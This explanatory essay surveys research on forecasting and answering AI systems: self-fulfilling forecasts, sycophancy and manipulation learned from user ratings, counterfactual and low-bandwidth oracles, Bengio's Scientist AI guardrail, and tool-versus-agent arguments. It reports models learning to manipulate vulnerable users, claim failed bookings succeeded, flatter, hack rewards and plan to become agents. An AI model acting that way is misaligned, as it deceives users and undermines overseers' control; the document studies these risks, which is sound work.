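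The forecaster's record would not reveal the problem. If the forecaster published 0.97 for a hundred such banks, about 97 would fail, and it would look well calibrated. King and Mertens, who study self-fulfilling prophecies in automated prediction, note that a history of accuracy normally seems to count in a predictor's favor, but argue that self-fulfilling predictions are flawed even when they are true. To find the harm, someone would have to ask what would have happened if the newspaper had published a different number.

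*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) uses a version of the bank example in which the chance of a run rises gradually with the forecast. Only the forecasts 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 are self-fulfilling. The expected squared error is 0.24 for the middle one and 0.09 for each of the others. The score therefore rules out the middle forecast but gives no reason to prefer a bank that probably survives to one that probably collapses.

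They also show that the best-scoring forecast may not be honest. For example, a forecast that a bank has a 0.6 probability of failing might be self-fulfilling, with half of any change in the forecast passing through to the real probability. An honest forecast of 0.6 has an expected squared error of 0.24. If the system instead forecasts certain failure, the real probability rises to 0.8. The forecast is then off by 0.2, but its expected squared error is only 0.20 because the outcome has become more predictable.

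Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild assumptions about how people react, the best-scoring forecast is almost never honest, except possibly when it gives some outcome zero probability. In simulations with five possible outcomes and randomly generated reactions, the average distance between the best-scoring forecast and the probabilities it produced was 0.10. Chan (2022) likewise found in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* that proper scoring rules can reward experts for manipulating the world with their predictions.

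Changing the scoring rule solves only part of the problem. Oesterheld and colleagues show that with two possible outcomes, a scoring rule can make the best-scoring forecast as close to honest as desired, but it has to penalize errors far more heavily at some probabilities than at others. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can guarantee this.

A forecaster that answers many questions could also improve its average score by changing which questions people ask. An honest forecast has an expected squared error of 0.25 for a coin toss and about 0.01 for an event with a 99% chance. If some answers lead users to ask more easy questions, selection for average accuracy favors those answers, even if the easy questions are useless. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* attributes this concern to Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, along with the related concern that an oracle might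 simplify the world to make it easier to predict.

### Which training set-ups create the pressure

Whether a system learns to give the forecasts that score best depends on how its developer trains it, and seemingly small differences in training matter. Oesterheld and colleagues analyze several set-ups, and the first bank example shows how they differ.

If developers train a model only on historical records, as in the first stage of training a language model, its forecasts cannot change the outcomes, so training does not reward it for influencing them.

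Suppose instead that the newspaper publishes each forecast, waits to see whether the bank fails, and adjusts the model's weights to bring the forecast closer to that outcome. This is ordinary gradient training on live data. Each adjustment treats the outcome as given and ignores the forecast's effect on it. If the model starts at 0.2, about one bank in ten fails and the forecast drifts down toward 0.10. If it starts at 0.4, nearly every bank fails and the forecast climbs toward 0.97. Training can therefore still produce a forecaster that causes runs, but only because of where it started. A model that starts at 0.2 does not move toward 0.97, even though its error would be lower there.

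Some kinds of reinforcement learning create that pull, because the reward for each forecast comes after depositors have reacted. After trying forecasts above and below 0.3, the system will learn that high ones earn smaller penalties. A developer creates the same pull by running several forecasters in public and keeping the most accurate, even if each was trained in the ordinary way.

| Training set-up | Rewards influence over the outcome? | Likely result for the bank |
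|---|---|---|
| Prediction of past records | No | No pressure toward a run |
| Gradient training toward each live outcome | No | 0.10 or 0.97, depending on the starting point |
| Reinforcement learning on the score after publication | Yes | 0.97, once it has tried high forecasts |
| Choosing among versions by their live accuracy | Yes | A version that forecasts 0.97 |

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, tested the effect of adding such a selection step. Their learner predicted two quantities that each averaged zero, so the right guess for both was zero. But if it guessed above 0.5 for one, the other stopped varying on the next step and became perfectly predictable. A guess just over 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the squared error now but reduces later error.

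With ordinary gradient training, the learner did not exploit this opportunity. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and periodically replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. The measure of error stayed the same, but learners now often made the wrong guess that improved their later results. Population-based training compared learners after their guesses had had time to change the data, so it could select for an effect that gradient training could not detect. Krueger and colleagues call an incentive "hidden" if it exists but the learner behaves as though it did not, and they warn that a seemingly harmless change to the training method can reveal it.

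Their experiment used a toy problem, and the other results on this mechanism are proofs and simulations. These results show which behaviors certain kinds of training reward, but not how strongly a real forecaster would respond. That would depend on how many people follow its forecasts and on whether training includes enough different forecasts to reveal the effects of each.

A system can also arrive at a self-fulfilling forecast without being trained on people's reactions. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren't Always About Self-Awareness* describes a hypothetical predictor whose operators keep asking it the same question. The predictor takes its previous answer into account each time, and its answers keep changing until it happens to give one that stays correct after people hear it.

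In Armstrong and O'Rourke's simulation of fictional companies, a company's profit is 70% of what it would have been without a forecast, plus 60% of the forecast profit. If a company would have made 6, publishing a forecast of 6 raises its profit to 7.8. Publishing 7.8 raises it to 8.88, and further rounds bring it closer to 10.5, where the forecast matches the result. That is 75% more than the company would have made without a forecast. This self-fulfilling forecast does no obvious harm, but the same arithmetic could apply to a forecast of panic buying.

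### Plans whose summaries leave out the harm

A planning system can mislead people without aiming to deceive them or forecasting how they will react. It ranks plans by a stated criterion, such as speed or cost, and reports the best one. If the criterion leaves out some harm, the top plan may cause that harm, and a summary based on the same criterion will not mention it.

Route planners already steer people on a small scale. An app that ranks routes by one driver's travel time can give that driver an accurate estimate without showing what happens when thousands of drivers follow the same advice, such as queues on residential side streets. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* points out that such advice can change traffic patterns enough to make driving in an area worse, and that people regularly accuse Google Maps and Waze of this, especially in Los Angeles.

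Karnofsky's safeguard is that a person reads the plan before anyone acts on it. In *Tools versus agents*, Stuart Armstrong replied by imagining a superintelligent planner asked to prevent human suffering. By that criterion, killing everyone could rank above curing all diseases. The user would pick the second plan if the two were labelled that way, but a detailed plan would be a list of steps, such as running an algorithm, funding a particular laboratory and sending a certain email to a politician, and the user couldn't work out where they led. The user would have to rely on the system's summary of the plan, so safety would depend on how the system produced that summary.

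Specifying a good summary is difficult. If the rule is that people should later agree the summary was good, a plan that changes what people think could satisfy it. If the rule is a fixed list of facts to report, the summary will omit anything the designers forgot to include. People also can't easily check the summaries by comparing them, because they don't know what the plans really do. Armstrong accepts that people could train the system on small problems and make spot checks, but he considers this weak protection for a plan that would affect the whole world.

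Eliezer Yudkowsky makes a similar point in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*. When the chess computer Deep Blue recommended a move, its full reason was a search through too many positions for anyone to read. Requiring plans that people can understand creates new ways to go wrong if the system selects explanations for their effect on the user. Yudkowsky borrows an example from a reader, in which a patient asks for the cheapest way to be rid of a disease. The system replies that the patient will certainly die soon, and the patient, in despair, dies by suicide. The system's answer was accurate and met the request, since it led to the end of the disease at no cost.

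The route planner's score depends only on the route. In the doomed patient's case, the score depends on what the patient does after reading the answer, so the system selects words for their effect. A commenter on Armstrong's post identified this as the central issue, because the consequences of producing a plan start to matter once the measure includes how people respond to *seeing* it. Karnofsky's argument holds for a tool whose measure excludes the reader's reaction. Such a tool can still leave out a harm, but it has no tendency to pick the omission that the reader is least likely to notice.

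Another commenter objected that Armstrong had assumed an opaque system, whereas Karnofsky had meant a transparent one, whose reasoning people could inspect. In 2012 it was reasonable to hope for such a system. But today's leading models are large neural networks whose calculations nobody can read step by step, so Armstrong's assumption fits them better. His most alarming examples also require a planner that can find plans people can't stop, and a user who asks for something vast and follows the advice. When the request is ordinary, the harm is usually more mundane, such as a cheap supplier that turns out to be unreliable.

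### Answers trained on approval

Developers train commercial chatbots on ratings that usually favor helpful, accurate answers but can also favor flattering ones. Suppose 60% of users would approve of an honest reply to a question about their business plan, and 75% would approve of an enthusiastic one. Training on those ratings pushes the model toward enthusiasm, whatever the quality of the plan. Researchers call this tendency to tell users what they want to hear *sycophancy*. It is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure tends to stop tracking a goal once a process strongly optimizes the measure.

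A model trained in this way is rated by the same person its answers influence, so its influence can affect its reward directly, without a prediction having to come true as in the forecaster's case.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Marcus Williams and colleagues trained small language models by reinforcement learning on feedback from users simulated by another language model. The settings included a therapy-style conversation and a travel-booking assistant. The models reliably learned harmful ways to get good feedback, such as encouraging a user's drug habit or claiming that a failed booking had gone through.

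In one version, only 2% of the simulated users were vulnerable to manipulation. The models learned to recognize and manipulate those users while behaving properly with almost everyone else. Suppose manipulation gains half a point of reward with a vulnerable user and loses half a point with anyone else. Manipulating everyone would lose 0.48 points per conversation on average, while manipulating only the vulnerable 2% would gain 0.01. Training can still find this second strategy because no loss offsets the small gain. A developer who checked a random sample of conversations would mostly see good behavior.

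Williams and colleagues also tried mixing in safety training and using another model to filter out bad responses. These measures helped in some settings but led to subtler manipulation in others. The users were simulated and the models are now old, so the experiment is weak evidence of how often current chatbots manipulate people. It does show that training on approval can produce manipulation that nobody intended.

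A milder version reached the public in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model praised poor ideas and validated users' doubts and anger. OpenAI began withdrawing the update within days. The company said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this and other changes had probably weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

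OpenAI also said that the update had done well in standard evaluations and that users who tried it in a comparison test seemed to like it. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but none of the tests that OpenAI used to decide on a release specifically measured sycophancy. Because OpenAI released several changes together, we can't isolate the effect of the ratings, but the episode shows that a comparison based on users' preferences may miss a fault that users enjoy.

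In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (2026), Myra Cheng and colleagues measured how sycophancy affects people. They first compared 11 leading models with human advisers on questions about personal behavior. The models endorsed the user's actions 49% more often than people did, including when those actions involved deception or other harm.

They then ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 participants in total. Some participants read replies to a described conflict, and others discussed a real conflict of their own with a model. The replies were either sycophantic or did not simply take the user's side. After a single interaction, participants who received sycophantic replies were more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also trusted the sycophantic model more and preferred it.

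Cheng and colleagues found that people rated flattering advice more highly, so training on their ratings is likely to reinforce flattery. If people could tell that flattery was giving them bad advice, they would rate it down and training would correct the fault. The experiments measured attitudes and intentions, not how many friendships or marriages suffered as a result. But very large numbers of people now ask chatbots for advice, so even a small average effect could matter.

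### Persuasion that somebody ordered

Sycophancy influences people without anyone having asked for it. When a political campaign instructs a chatbot to win votes, however, the campaign chooses the aim and uses the model for arguments, much as a criminal might use it for missing knowledge. Evidence that models are persuasive when told to be therefore doesn't show that they steer people without such instructions. It does show how much their answers can influence people if something else, such as a reward for approval, starts to select for influence.

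In 2025, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues published *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, the largest study of AI models instructed to persuade people. In three experiments with 76,977 people in Britain, 19 language models argued for assigned positions on 707 political issues. The researchers measured persuasion by how much participants' agreement with a position, on a 100-point scale, differed from a control group's. They also checked the accuracy of more than 466,000 claims the models made.

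GPT-4o was about 41% more persuasive in a conversation than in a single written message. Training models specifically to persuade increased their effect by up to 51%, and changing their instructions increased it by up to 27%. Tailoring arguments to the individual added much less. The most effective instruction was to provide a lot of facts and evidence. Combining the methods that worked best produced an average shift of about 16 points.

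These effects are large for political persuasion, but the participants had agreed to join a study and stayed for the conversation. Many voters would ignore a campaign's chatbot or close the window. The experiments also used models from 2025 or earlier, so they don't measure how persuasive current models are.

The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate, although Hackenburg and colleagues had asked for persuasion and never for false claims. In the most persuasive set-up, about 30% of the checkable claims were inaccurate. A campaign using the same methods could therefore spread a lot of misinformation without asking for any, and this might convince its supporters as much as its opponents.

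## Answering systems built to have no stake in outcomes, and whether they stay that way

A forecaster can improve its score by causing a bank run only if the score depends on what happens after people read the forecast. Researchers have tried to prevent this in two ways. In the older approach, they assume that an oracle will do anything to get reward, so they restrict either its rewards or its answers. In the newer one, they try to train a system that has no stake in the effects of its answers.

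### Two ways to restrain an oracle

Armstrong and O'Rourke proposed two oracle designs meant to be safe even if escaping would serve the oracle's goals. The first, the *counterfactual oracle*, is rewarded for accuracy only on the rare occasions when nobody sees its answer.

1. A person asks about something measurable, such as whether a bank will fail this year.
2. The oracle answers, and a random draw decides whether to hide the answer. The chance of hiding it is small.
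3. If the answer stays visible, the oracle gets a reward of zero and shuts down. Only then does anyone read it.
4. If the draw hides the answer, nobody ever reads it. An automatic system waits for the real outcome and rewards the oracle for accuracy, using a proper scoring rule.

The oracle's reward is already set to zero by the time anyone reads its answer, so persuading a reader to release it would not increase that reward. Its best strategy is to predict what will happen if nobody sees the prediction.

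To illustrate, suppose the bank from the earlier example is as safe with no published forecast as with a low one, and compare it with a more fragile bank.

| Chance that the bank fails | Sturdy bank | Fragile bank |
|---|---|---|
| No published forecast | 0.10 | 0.35 |
| Published forecast below 0.3 | 0.10 | 0.35 |
| Published forecast of 0.3 or more | 0.97 | 0.97 |

A forecast that nobody sees can't start a run, so for the sturdy bank, a hidden forecast of 0.97 has an expected squared error of about 0.85, compared with 0.09 for a hidden forecast of 0.10. The oracle therefore answers 0.10. When the newspaper prints that, depositors stay calm and the forecast is correct.

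For the fragile bank, the oracle gives a 0.35 probability of failure, which is correct if the forecast isn't published. But publishing it starts a run, which raises the probability to 0.97. The design removes the reward for causing harm, so the oracle had no reason to seek the run. An honest answer can still cause harm by accident, though.

Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network in this way on their fictional companies, whose profits respond to forecasts. The network learned only from hidden forecasts, and its error on those fell to zero, but its published forecasts stayed wrong because publishing them changed the profits. The design therefore suits questions such as next month's rainfall, where publishing the answer does not affect the outcome.

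The need to score hidden answers also limits what people can ask. The outcome has to be defined precisely enough for an automatic system to measure, and that system has to resist manipulation. Asking whether a medical treatment will work is useful only if someone tests the treatment even when the answer stays hidden. Asking for a plan is harder still, because people can't carry out a plan they haven't read.

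People also have to go without some answers. They can't replace a hidden answer by asking a second oracle the same question, because the first oracle might expect this, and its reward would then depend on a world in which people had read a forecast. The oracle also learns slowly. If the draw hides one answer in a hundred, the oracle needs 10,000 separate draws to get feedback on 100 of them, although each draw can cover many questions.

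The second design, the *low-bandwidth oracle*, lets people read every answer but restricts the oracle to a short list of answers they believe are harmless. In the extreme case, it can say only yes or no, and neither word is likely to persuade anyone to release it. Designers could also estimate the length of the shortest dangerous message and allow only answers shorter than that. The oracle's reward must depend on one answer at a time. Otherwise, it might spread a dangerous message over several replies that each look safe.

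This design can handle vaguer questions because people can judge the results themselves. For example, to find out which research project deserves money, they could fund the oracle's choice and a random one, then reward the oracle based on how much better its choice turned out.

However, the oracle gives the wrong answer about the bank. If it says that the sturdy bank will fail, and depositors treat this as a high forecast, it is right 97% of the time. If it says that the bank will survive, it is right 90% of the time, so it gets more reward by causing the run. Armstrong and O'Rourke recommend asking only questions for which publishing an answer doesn't change which answer is best. The question about the bank fails that test because publishing the answer changes the best answer from "survive" to "fail".

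Short answers also carry little information. A five-bit answer can pick out one of 32 options. A question with 1,024 options needs a ten-bit answer, and splitting it between two five-bit oracles is unsafe unless people can check the first half of the answer before asking for the second. Otherwise, each oracle could supply half of a dangerous message. A system limited to such short answers couldn't explain a tax form or find the fault in a program, and most of what people want from an answering system is help of this kind.

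### Training a predictor that has no stake

Both designs try to contain an oracle that already seeks reward. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues instead proposed building a system without such goals. Their *Scientist AI* would explain the world from observations rather than act in it to imitate or please people. It would consist of a world model, which generates theories to explain data, and an inference machine, which answers questions. They suggested using it to speed up research and to check the actions of AI agents that other people build.

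In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) developed a formal argument about the Scientist AI's central component, the Predictor, which assigns probabilities to statements. They trace unwanted goals to two features of current training, both of which the Scientist AI would change. First, a model that learns to continue human text may also learn to imitate human drives such as self-preservation. Second, training on people's ratings rewards answers for their effect on the rater.

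First, its training data would separate claims from facts. Most text would be recorded as something somebody said, so "The bank is sound" might become "the bank's chairman said on 3 May that the bank is sound." Only measurements, proofs and the results of running programs would be recorded as facts. The Predictor would also have to estimate whether each claim was true, treating its truth as one possible explanation of why someone made it. The chairman may have said the bank is sound because it is, or to prevent a run. A model trained only to continue text learns what chairmen tend to say, but the Predictor should learn how likely their statements are to be true.

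The Predictor's target is the *Bayesian posterior*, the probabilities that follow from some starting assumptions and all the data. Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor honest if it aims at those probabilities regardless of its answers' effects, so an honest Predictor can still be wrong. For hard questions, another component proposes intermediate statements, such as the steps of a proof, and the Predictor estimates how likely each one is to be true. People can read these statements to see what an answer is based on.

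Second, training would never reward the effects of answers. Developers would fix the dataset in advance. They couldn't adjust the Predictor in response to what happened after they published its forecasts, or keep whichever version had proved most accurate in use, because both methods can favor forecasts that cause a bank run. They could add later events to a larger dataset for a new round of training, but only as more records to explain. The Predictor would still learn to forecast the effects of its own answers, as it would forecast anything else.

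Bengio and colleagues illustrate the difference with a number that moves up or down by one at each step. If the published forecast gives an upward step a probability between one quarter and three quarters, that becomes the actual probability. Any forecast in that range is therefore correct, so a system with a goal could choose the forecasts that serve it. To bring the number to 10, it could forecast three quarters whenever the number was below 10 and one quarter whenever it was above, and its record would still look perfectly calibrated.

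Now suppose we swap up and down. Nothing in the example favors either direction, so a Predictor with no stake in the outcome should treat the two versions alike. Any pull toward 10 must then come with an equal pull toward −10, which makes it impossible to steer the number to 10 from every side. Steering to 0 remains possible because the swap leaves 0 unchanged, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this gap. They require only the training process to be symmetric, since a partly trained Predictor will make errors that favor one direction.

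Ordinary program code would decide which answers to release, using the Predictor's estimates. For the sturdy bank, the code could query the Predictor for the probability of failure after each possible forecast. Forecasts of 0.10 and 0.97 would each prove correct if released, and the code could choose the less harmful one by a rule that people had written and could audit.

The code would then apply a *guardrail*, comparing the odds of a specified harm if it released the answer with the odds if it said nothing, and withholding any answer that raised them too much. For the fragile bank, the only forecast that would be accurate once published is a 0.97 probability of failure. Publishing it would raise the odds of failure about sixtyfold, from 0.54 to 32, so the guardrail would withhold it. This avoids the bank run that the counterfactual oracle accidentally caused, provided that saying nothing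 is safer.

People still have to define what counts as harm. Bengio and colleagues accept that a definition robust enough to withstand strong optimization would arguably solve the whole problem of aligning AI with human aims. Their definition can be less perfect, because training never optimizes the Predictor against it.

### What the safety bound assumes

The guardrail relies on the Predictor's own estimates of harm, so it fails if those estimates are too low. Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor *dangerous* if using it, even with the guardrail, would raise the probability of the specified harm above an acceptable limit. They prove that the probability of training such a Predictor is at most the product of two numbers.

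To define these numbers, they group all possible Predictors by their *loss*, the penalty that training tries to reduce, so the Predictors in each group are about equally accurate overall. The first number is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group when the weights are still random. The second is the largest factor by which training can multiply a group's dangerous share. For example, if at most one in a billion Predictors in each group is dangerous, and training multiplies that share by at most 1,000, the chance of getting a dangerous Predictor is at most one in a million.

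The proof takes only a few lines, so the argument for safety depends almost entirely on whether both numbers are small. It also requires that training does not reward consequences, that nobody has rigged the data or the starting assumptions, and that even a perfectly honest Predictor behind the guardrail would be safe over a long series of answers. The last condition matters because many small increases in risk could add up to a large one.

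Bengio and colleagues consider only harms that require many coordinated mistakes, so they expect dangerous Predictors to be rare. In one example, the Predictor acts as a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot, and serious harm requires it to approve 100 bad replies to each of 100 users. If one Predictor in a hundred made any given mistake, and the mistakes were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be 0.01 to the power of 10,000, or 10 to the power of −20,000. They say this is only an illustration and that the theorem does not assume independence.

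In practice, a neural network's mistakes often share a cause. A Predictor that has wrongly learned that agreeing with a user is always harmless could approve all 10,000 replies for that one reason. If one Predictor in a hundred has this flaw, then one in a hundred is dangerous, even if none of them has a hidden goal. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate of how rare dangerous Predictors are can fail if harmful errors coincide with common kinds of variation among equally accurate Predictors.

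They argue that such a flaw would usually conflict with other things the Predictor has learned, so training would penalize it. That should work for flaws the data can reveal. But if the data contains little about slow psychological harm, even the ideal Predictor may fail to recognize it. Such harm would then not count as a danger under the theorem, which defines danger by the ideal Predictor's own judgment.

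Rarity is also hard to measure before training because a network with random weights almost never does anything complicated, whether useful or harmful. The bound requires dangerous Predictors to be rare among *accurate* ones, and too few random networks are accurate for anyone to check this by sampling. Training still finds accurate networks because it rewards accuracy. If some ways of becoming accurate also tend to produce hidden goals, training could greatly increase the share of accurate networks that are dangerous without ever rewarding harm. Bengio and colleagues expect any such link to be weak, since nothing in the training points toward harm, but this is an assumption about how neural networks learn, and the theorem doesn't prove it.

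The researchers suggest testing the assumption that dangerous Predictors are rare by training many Predictors, sorting them by loss and searching each group for dangerous ones. Finding many would refute the assumption, but finding none would not prove it. They say they have not formally established rarity for any specific scenario and that neither number in the bound can be computed directly in practice. They also specify what the relabeling of text must achieve, but give no finished algorithm for it. A separate result does not need the second number. It shows that the Predictor becomes safe as computing power grows without limit, if the ideal Predictor is safe, but it gives no assurance about the imperfect systems people would use in the meantime.

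The bound covers only dangers that arise within the Predictor. Bengio and colleagues exclude honest, uncoordinated mistakes that result from too little data or computing power. They also exclude human misuse, so the theorem doesn't protect against someone who asks an honest Predictor for help with a poison. An operator could set the guardrail to withhold such answers, but a malicious operator could remove it.

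Finally, they exclude agents built around the Predictor, although these would be easy to build. A short program could list possible actions, query the Predictor for the probability that each would achieve a goal, carry out the most promising one and repeat. The Predictor would still be honest and have no goal of its own, but the whole system would have one. Bengio and colleagues prefer this to a goal hidden in a network's weights because people can read and audit the program, but their bound does not show that the agent would be safe.

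### The argument that people will choose agents

If it is easy to turn a tool into an agent, a system will stay a tool only if people want it to. The essayist Gwern argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that people will prefer agents, because agents are more commercially valuable and learn better.

Human approval takes time, which creates a commercial incentive to remove it. Suppose an AI system takes ten minutes to prepare a decision and a person takes ten minutes to check it. Making the system a hundred times faster reduces the total only from 20 minutes to just over 10. As the system gets faster, the check accounts for a larger share of the total time, and the incentive to remove it grows.

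The human check may also become less useful. In "advanced chess," people and programs play as teams. According to Gwern, people at first chose most of the moves, and later picked from the program's suggestions. By about 2007, human errors, some as trivial as a misplaced click, increasingly decided games. Customers also often don't want advice, since someone who asks for driving directions usually just wants to arrive. Gwern accepts that regulation and fear of rare disasters may slow the shift to agents, but expects the pressure toward them to continue.

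A system that chooses what to examine can learn from much less data. Suppose a chemical becomes toxic at an unknown dose between 0 and 1,000 units. A system that sees results for random doses needs roughly a thousand results to locate the threshold to within about one unit. A system that chooses each dose needs only about ten, because it can halve the remaining range every time. A system can also surpass its human examples by learning from experience. AlphaGo first reached a professional standard by learning to predict human moves, then became superhuman by playing against itself.

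Many of Gwern's other examples involve choices inside a computation, such as which part of an image to examine, how long to calculate, or which training examples to study. These choices can aim solely at a more accurate answer, so a Scientist AI could have many of the same advantages. Bengio and colleagues would let the surrounding program search databases and run simulations, as long as success meant a better answer and not some effect on the world. They would not let the Predictor learn from the real-world results of its own actions. This restriction makes it much harder to learn skills such as gripping an object with a robot arm, because random movements almost never succeed and the learner has to build on its best attempts.

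Gwern also gives a "trivial proof" that agents do at least as well as tools. An agent can choose only to answer questions, so having the option to act cannot lower its best possible score. It can match the tool if acting doesn't help and do better if acting does. Gwern adds that the agent needs enough data to learn when to stop acting, and must look far enough ahead to benefit from exploration.

The proof compares the best possible agent with the best possible tool, but real developers have limited data and computing power. A larger set of options takes longer to search, and Gwern acknowledges that agents can need more data and computing power. The proof also covers only the score. If the score leaves out something that people care about, some of the agent's extra options will harm that thing while raising the score. The proof therefore shows that, in principle, agency need not make a system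 less capable. Whether a particular agent is more useful than a tool, or as safe, depends on how well its developers trained it and what they asked it to optimize.

Stuart Armstrong made a related argument in *Tools want to become agents*. If someone asks a planning tool for the best way to achieve a goal with the resources available, those resources include the tool itself, which may be the most capable of them. For almost any goal, Armstrong argues, the best plan would be "turn me into an agent AI with that goal." The plan might do this less openly, by copying the tool's software into another system or making people so reliant on the tool's advice that they always follow it.

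Despite the title, a tool could recommend turning itself into an agent without wanting anything, if it ranks plans by their results and counts itself among the available resources. A commenter objected that a tool told to do something finite and then stop would not create agents, because that would disobey the instruction to stop. The reply was that a tool could stop after suggesting a plan, and the plan could still involve creating an agent. The commenter answered that a tool told to make a million paperclips and stop would not turn itself into an agent with a lasting goal of making them, because that agent would never stop. A clear end point makes an open-ended agent less useful, but a temporary agent might still be the quickest way to make the paperclips. Someone would also have to carry out the plan, so the argument shows only what a tool might recommend, not that it could change itself.

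### Prediction and bounded services

One reply is that people will build agents, but agency is not what makes them intelligent. Learning to predict an enormous fixed body of data may be the most efficient way to turn computing power into ability, with an agent as a thin layer on top. The early ChatGPT models fit this description well, since nearly all their training compute went into predicting text, and a little further training turned the result into an assistant.

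If this is right, the most expensive part of an agent could be a predictor trained in the way that Bengio and colleagues propose. They argue that relabeling text keeps all the information in it, so their Predictor could in principle match an ordinary language model, though they have not tested this. But the reply also strengthens the commercial argument, because if agency is only a small addition to a predictor, a company that has already paid for the predictor can add agency cheaply and has little reason not to.

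Drexler (2019) argues in *Reframing Superintelligence* that general intelligence does not require a single agent. It could come from a large collection of AI services, each with a bounded task, including services that develop new ones. A translation system, for example, could use superhuman knowledge of chemistry, history and psychology, but its task would still end with the translated text. Optimizing it for quality and efficiency would concentrate its computation on that task. Some services would be agents, but people would build them for particular jobs. In Drexler's view, a self-improving agent with open-ended goals would offer customers little that these services didn't already provide.

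Drexler also doubts that competition would force people to give up strategic control. An AI system may have to respond to an attack faster than any person could, but people can still choose a strategy at their own pace from options that AI advisers have prepared. Gwern's argument about delay applies mainly to approving individual steps. It is much weaker for choosing overall aims, because people do that too rarely for a ten-minute delay to matter.

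Drexler concedes that such capable services could also build the open-ended agents he considers unnecessary, but argues that people could use equally capable security services to contain those agents. That would work only if people built the defenses before anyone built such an agent.

### What had happened by late 2026

Gwern's commercial prediction has largely come true. Genewein and colleagues list recent achievements that would have been very hard for a system that only answered questions. AI rewrote Bun, a software project of about 500,000 lines, in a different programming language in less than two weeks. It also autonomously found and confirmed nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, and drafted patches for them. Such work involves running code, seeing what fails and trying again many times. Much of the advantage would disappear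 if a person had to approve every attempt.

Genewein and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, explain the pressure toward autonomy similarly. Human feedback is slow and expensive during training and afterward, so developers have an incentive to use less of it. As corrections become rarer, a system depends more on its internal objectives, which may not be the ones its developers intended. Genewein and colleagues mention the Scientist AI as a possible alternative, but expect the most influential systems to be fully autonomous agents. DeepMind has a commercial interest in such agents, but the Bun and Linux examples, which come from outside the company, also suggest pressure toward autonomy.

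People have also carried out Armstrong's plan without a tool suggesting it. Developers could see that a model able to describe a series of steps would be more useful if it could take them, so they gave models tools and ran the models in a loop. Each addition was useful enough to justify making it.

The evidence on the role of prediction is mixed. Today's leading agents are built on models that first learned to predict text, which fits the reply to Gwern. But developers also train them with reinforcement learning on tasks such as programming, where the model learns from the results of its own attempts. Their success therefore doesn't show that prediction alone was enough, or that agency produced most of their ability.

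Drexler was right that much of the demand would be for bounded tasks. People generally ask an agent to finish a particular piece of work, such as converting one program, and they still choose the aim. But Drexler expected broad ability to come mostly from combining more specialized systems, and a single broad model can now translate, write code and plan. The limits on a task therefore depend more on the model's instructions and permissions than on what it can do. An operator can loosen those limits in minutes, without training a new system.

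Developers are therefore more likely to build the Scientist AI into agents than to replace agents with it. As a guardrail, it would not have to compete with agents at their own tasks, and an automatic check could be much faster than human approval. But Bengio and colleagues' bound does not cover this use. Their guardrail also needs a safe alternative when it rejects an action, and for an agent, doing nothing may not be safe. A self-driving car on a motorway, for example, cannot stop steering. The operator would also have to decide how much risk to allow, under the same commercial pressure that favored removing human checks.

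## How a strong optimizer of a narrow measure does harm

A system that optimizes hard for one measure can do harm even if its developer, operator and users mean well. It finds options that score highly, and some of those score highly only because the measure overstates their value.

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes how researchers used reinforcement learning to train an agent on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. The game awards points for hitting targets along the route but none for progress around the course. The researchers assumed that the score would still reflect how well the agent raced. Instead, the agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, yet it scored 20% more on average than human players.

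DeepMind (2020) explains the targets in CoastRunners as a *shaping reward*, which an agent receives on the way to a goal to make the task easier to learn. A shaping reward can change which strategy is best unless it is "potential-based", which means, roughly, that every position has a fixed value and the reward for each move is the change in value. A boat that circled back to where it started would then gain nothing overall, but the targets in CoastRunners rewarded the boat again on every lap of the lagoon.

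*Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* (2026) reproduces the problem in a much simpler world, a boat race on a five-by-five grid with four arrows around a central wall. Each move costs one point, and entering an arrow tile in the right direction earns three. An agent can therefore gain one point every two moves by stepping off an arrow and back on again, without ever going around the wall. An agent trained on these points alone discovers the exploit by itself. The researchers wanted well-behaved agents for their experiment, so they had to train on a separate measure of true performance instead.

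### When more selection stops helping

To see when Goodhart's law applies, we can write the measure as *M* = *V* + error, where *V* is the value people care about. If *V* and the error are independent, and each follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, an option's expected value is half its score *M*. The highest-scoring of ten options has an expected value of about 1.1, and the highest-scoring of a million about 3.4. The winner's score is higher than its value on average, but choosing from more options still helps. More generally, if the error has standard deviation *σ*, the expected value is *M* / (1 + *σ*²).

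This result depends on how quickly large errors become rare. Suppose instead that value runs from 0 for a useless option to 1 for a perfect one, and that a system accepts only options scoring above a threshold *m*. A perfect option passes if its error is above *m* − 1, while a useless one needs an error above *m*. The table shows how many times more likely a perfect option is to pass than a useless one.

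| Type of error | Threshold of 2 | Threshold of 11 | Threshold of 101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, standard deviation 1 | 7 | 40,000 | More than 10⁴³ |
| Exponential, average 1 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| Power law, where the chance of an error above *x* falls as *x* to the power −2.5 | 5.7 | 1.3 | 1.03 |

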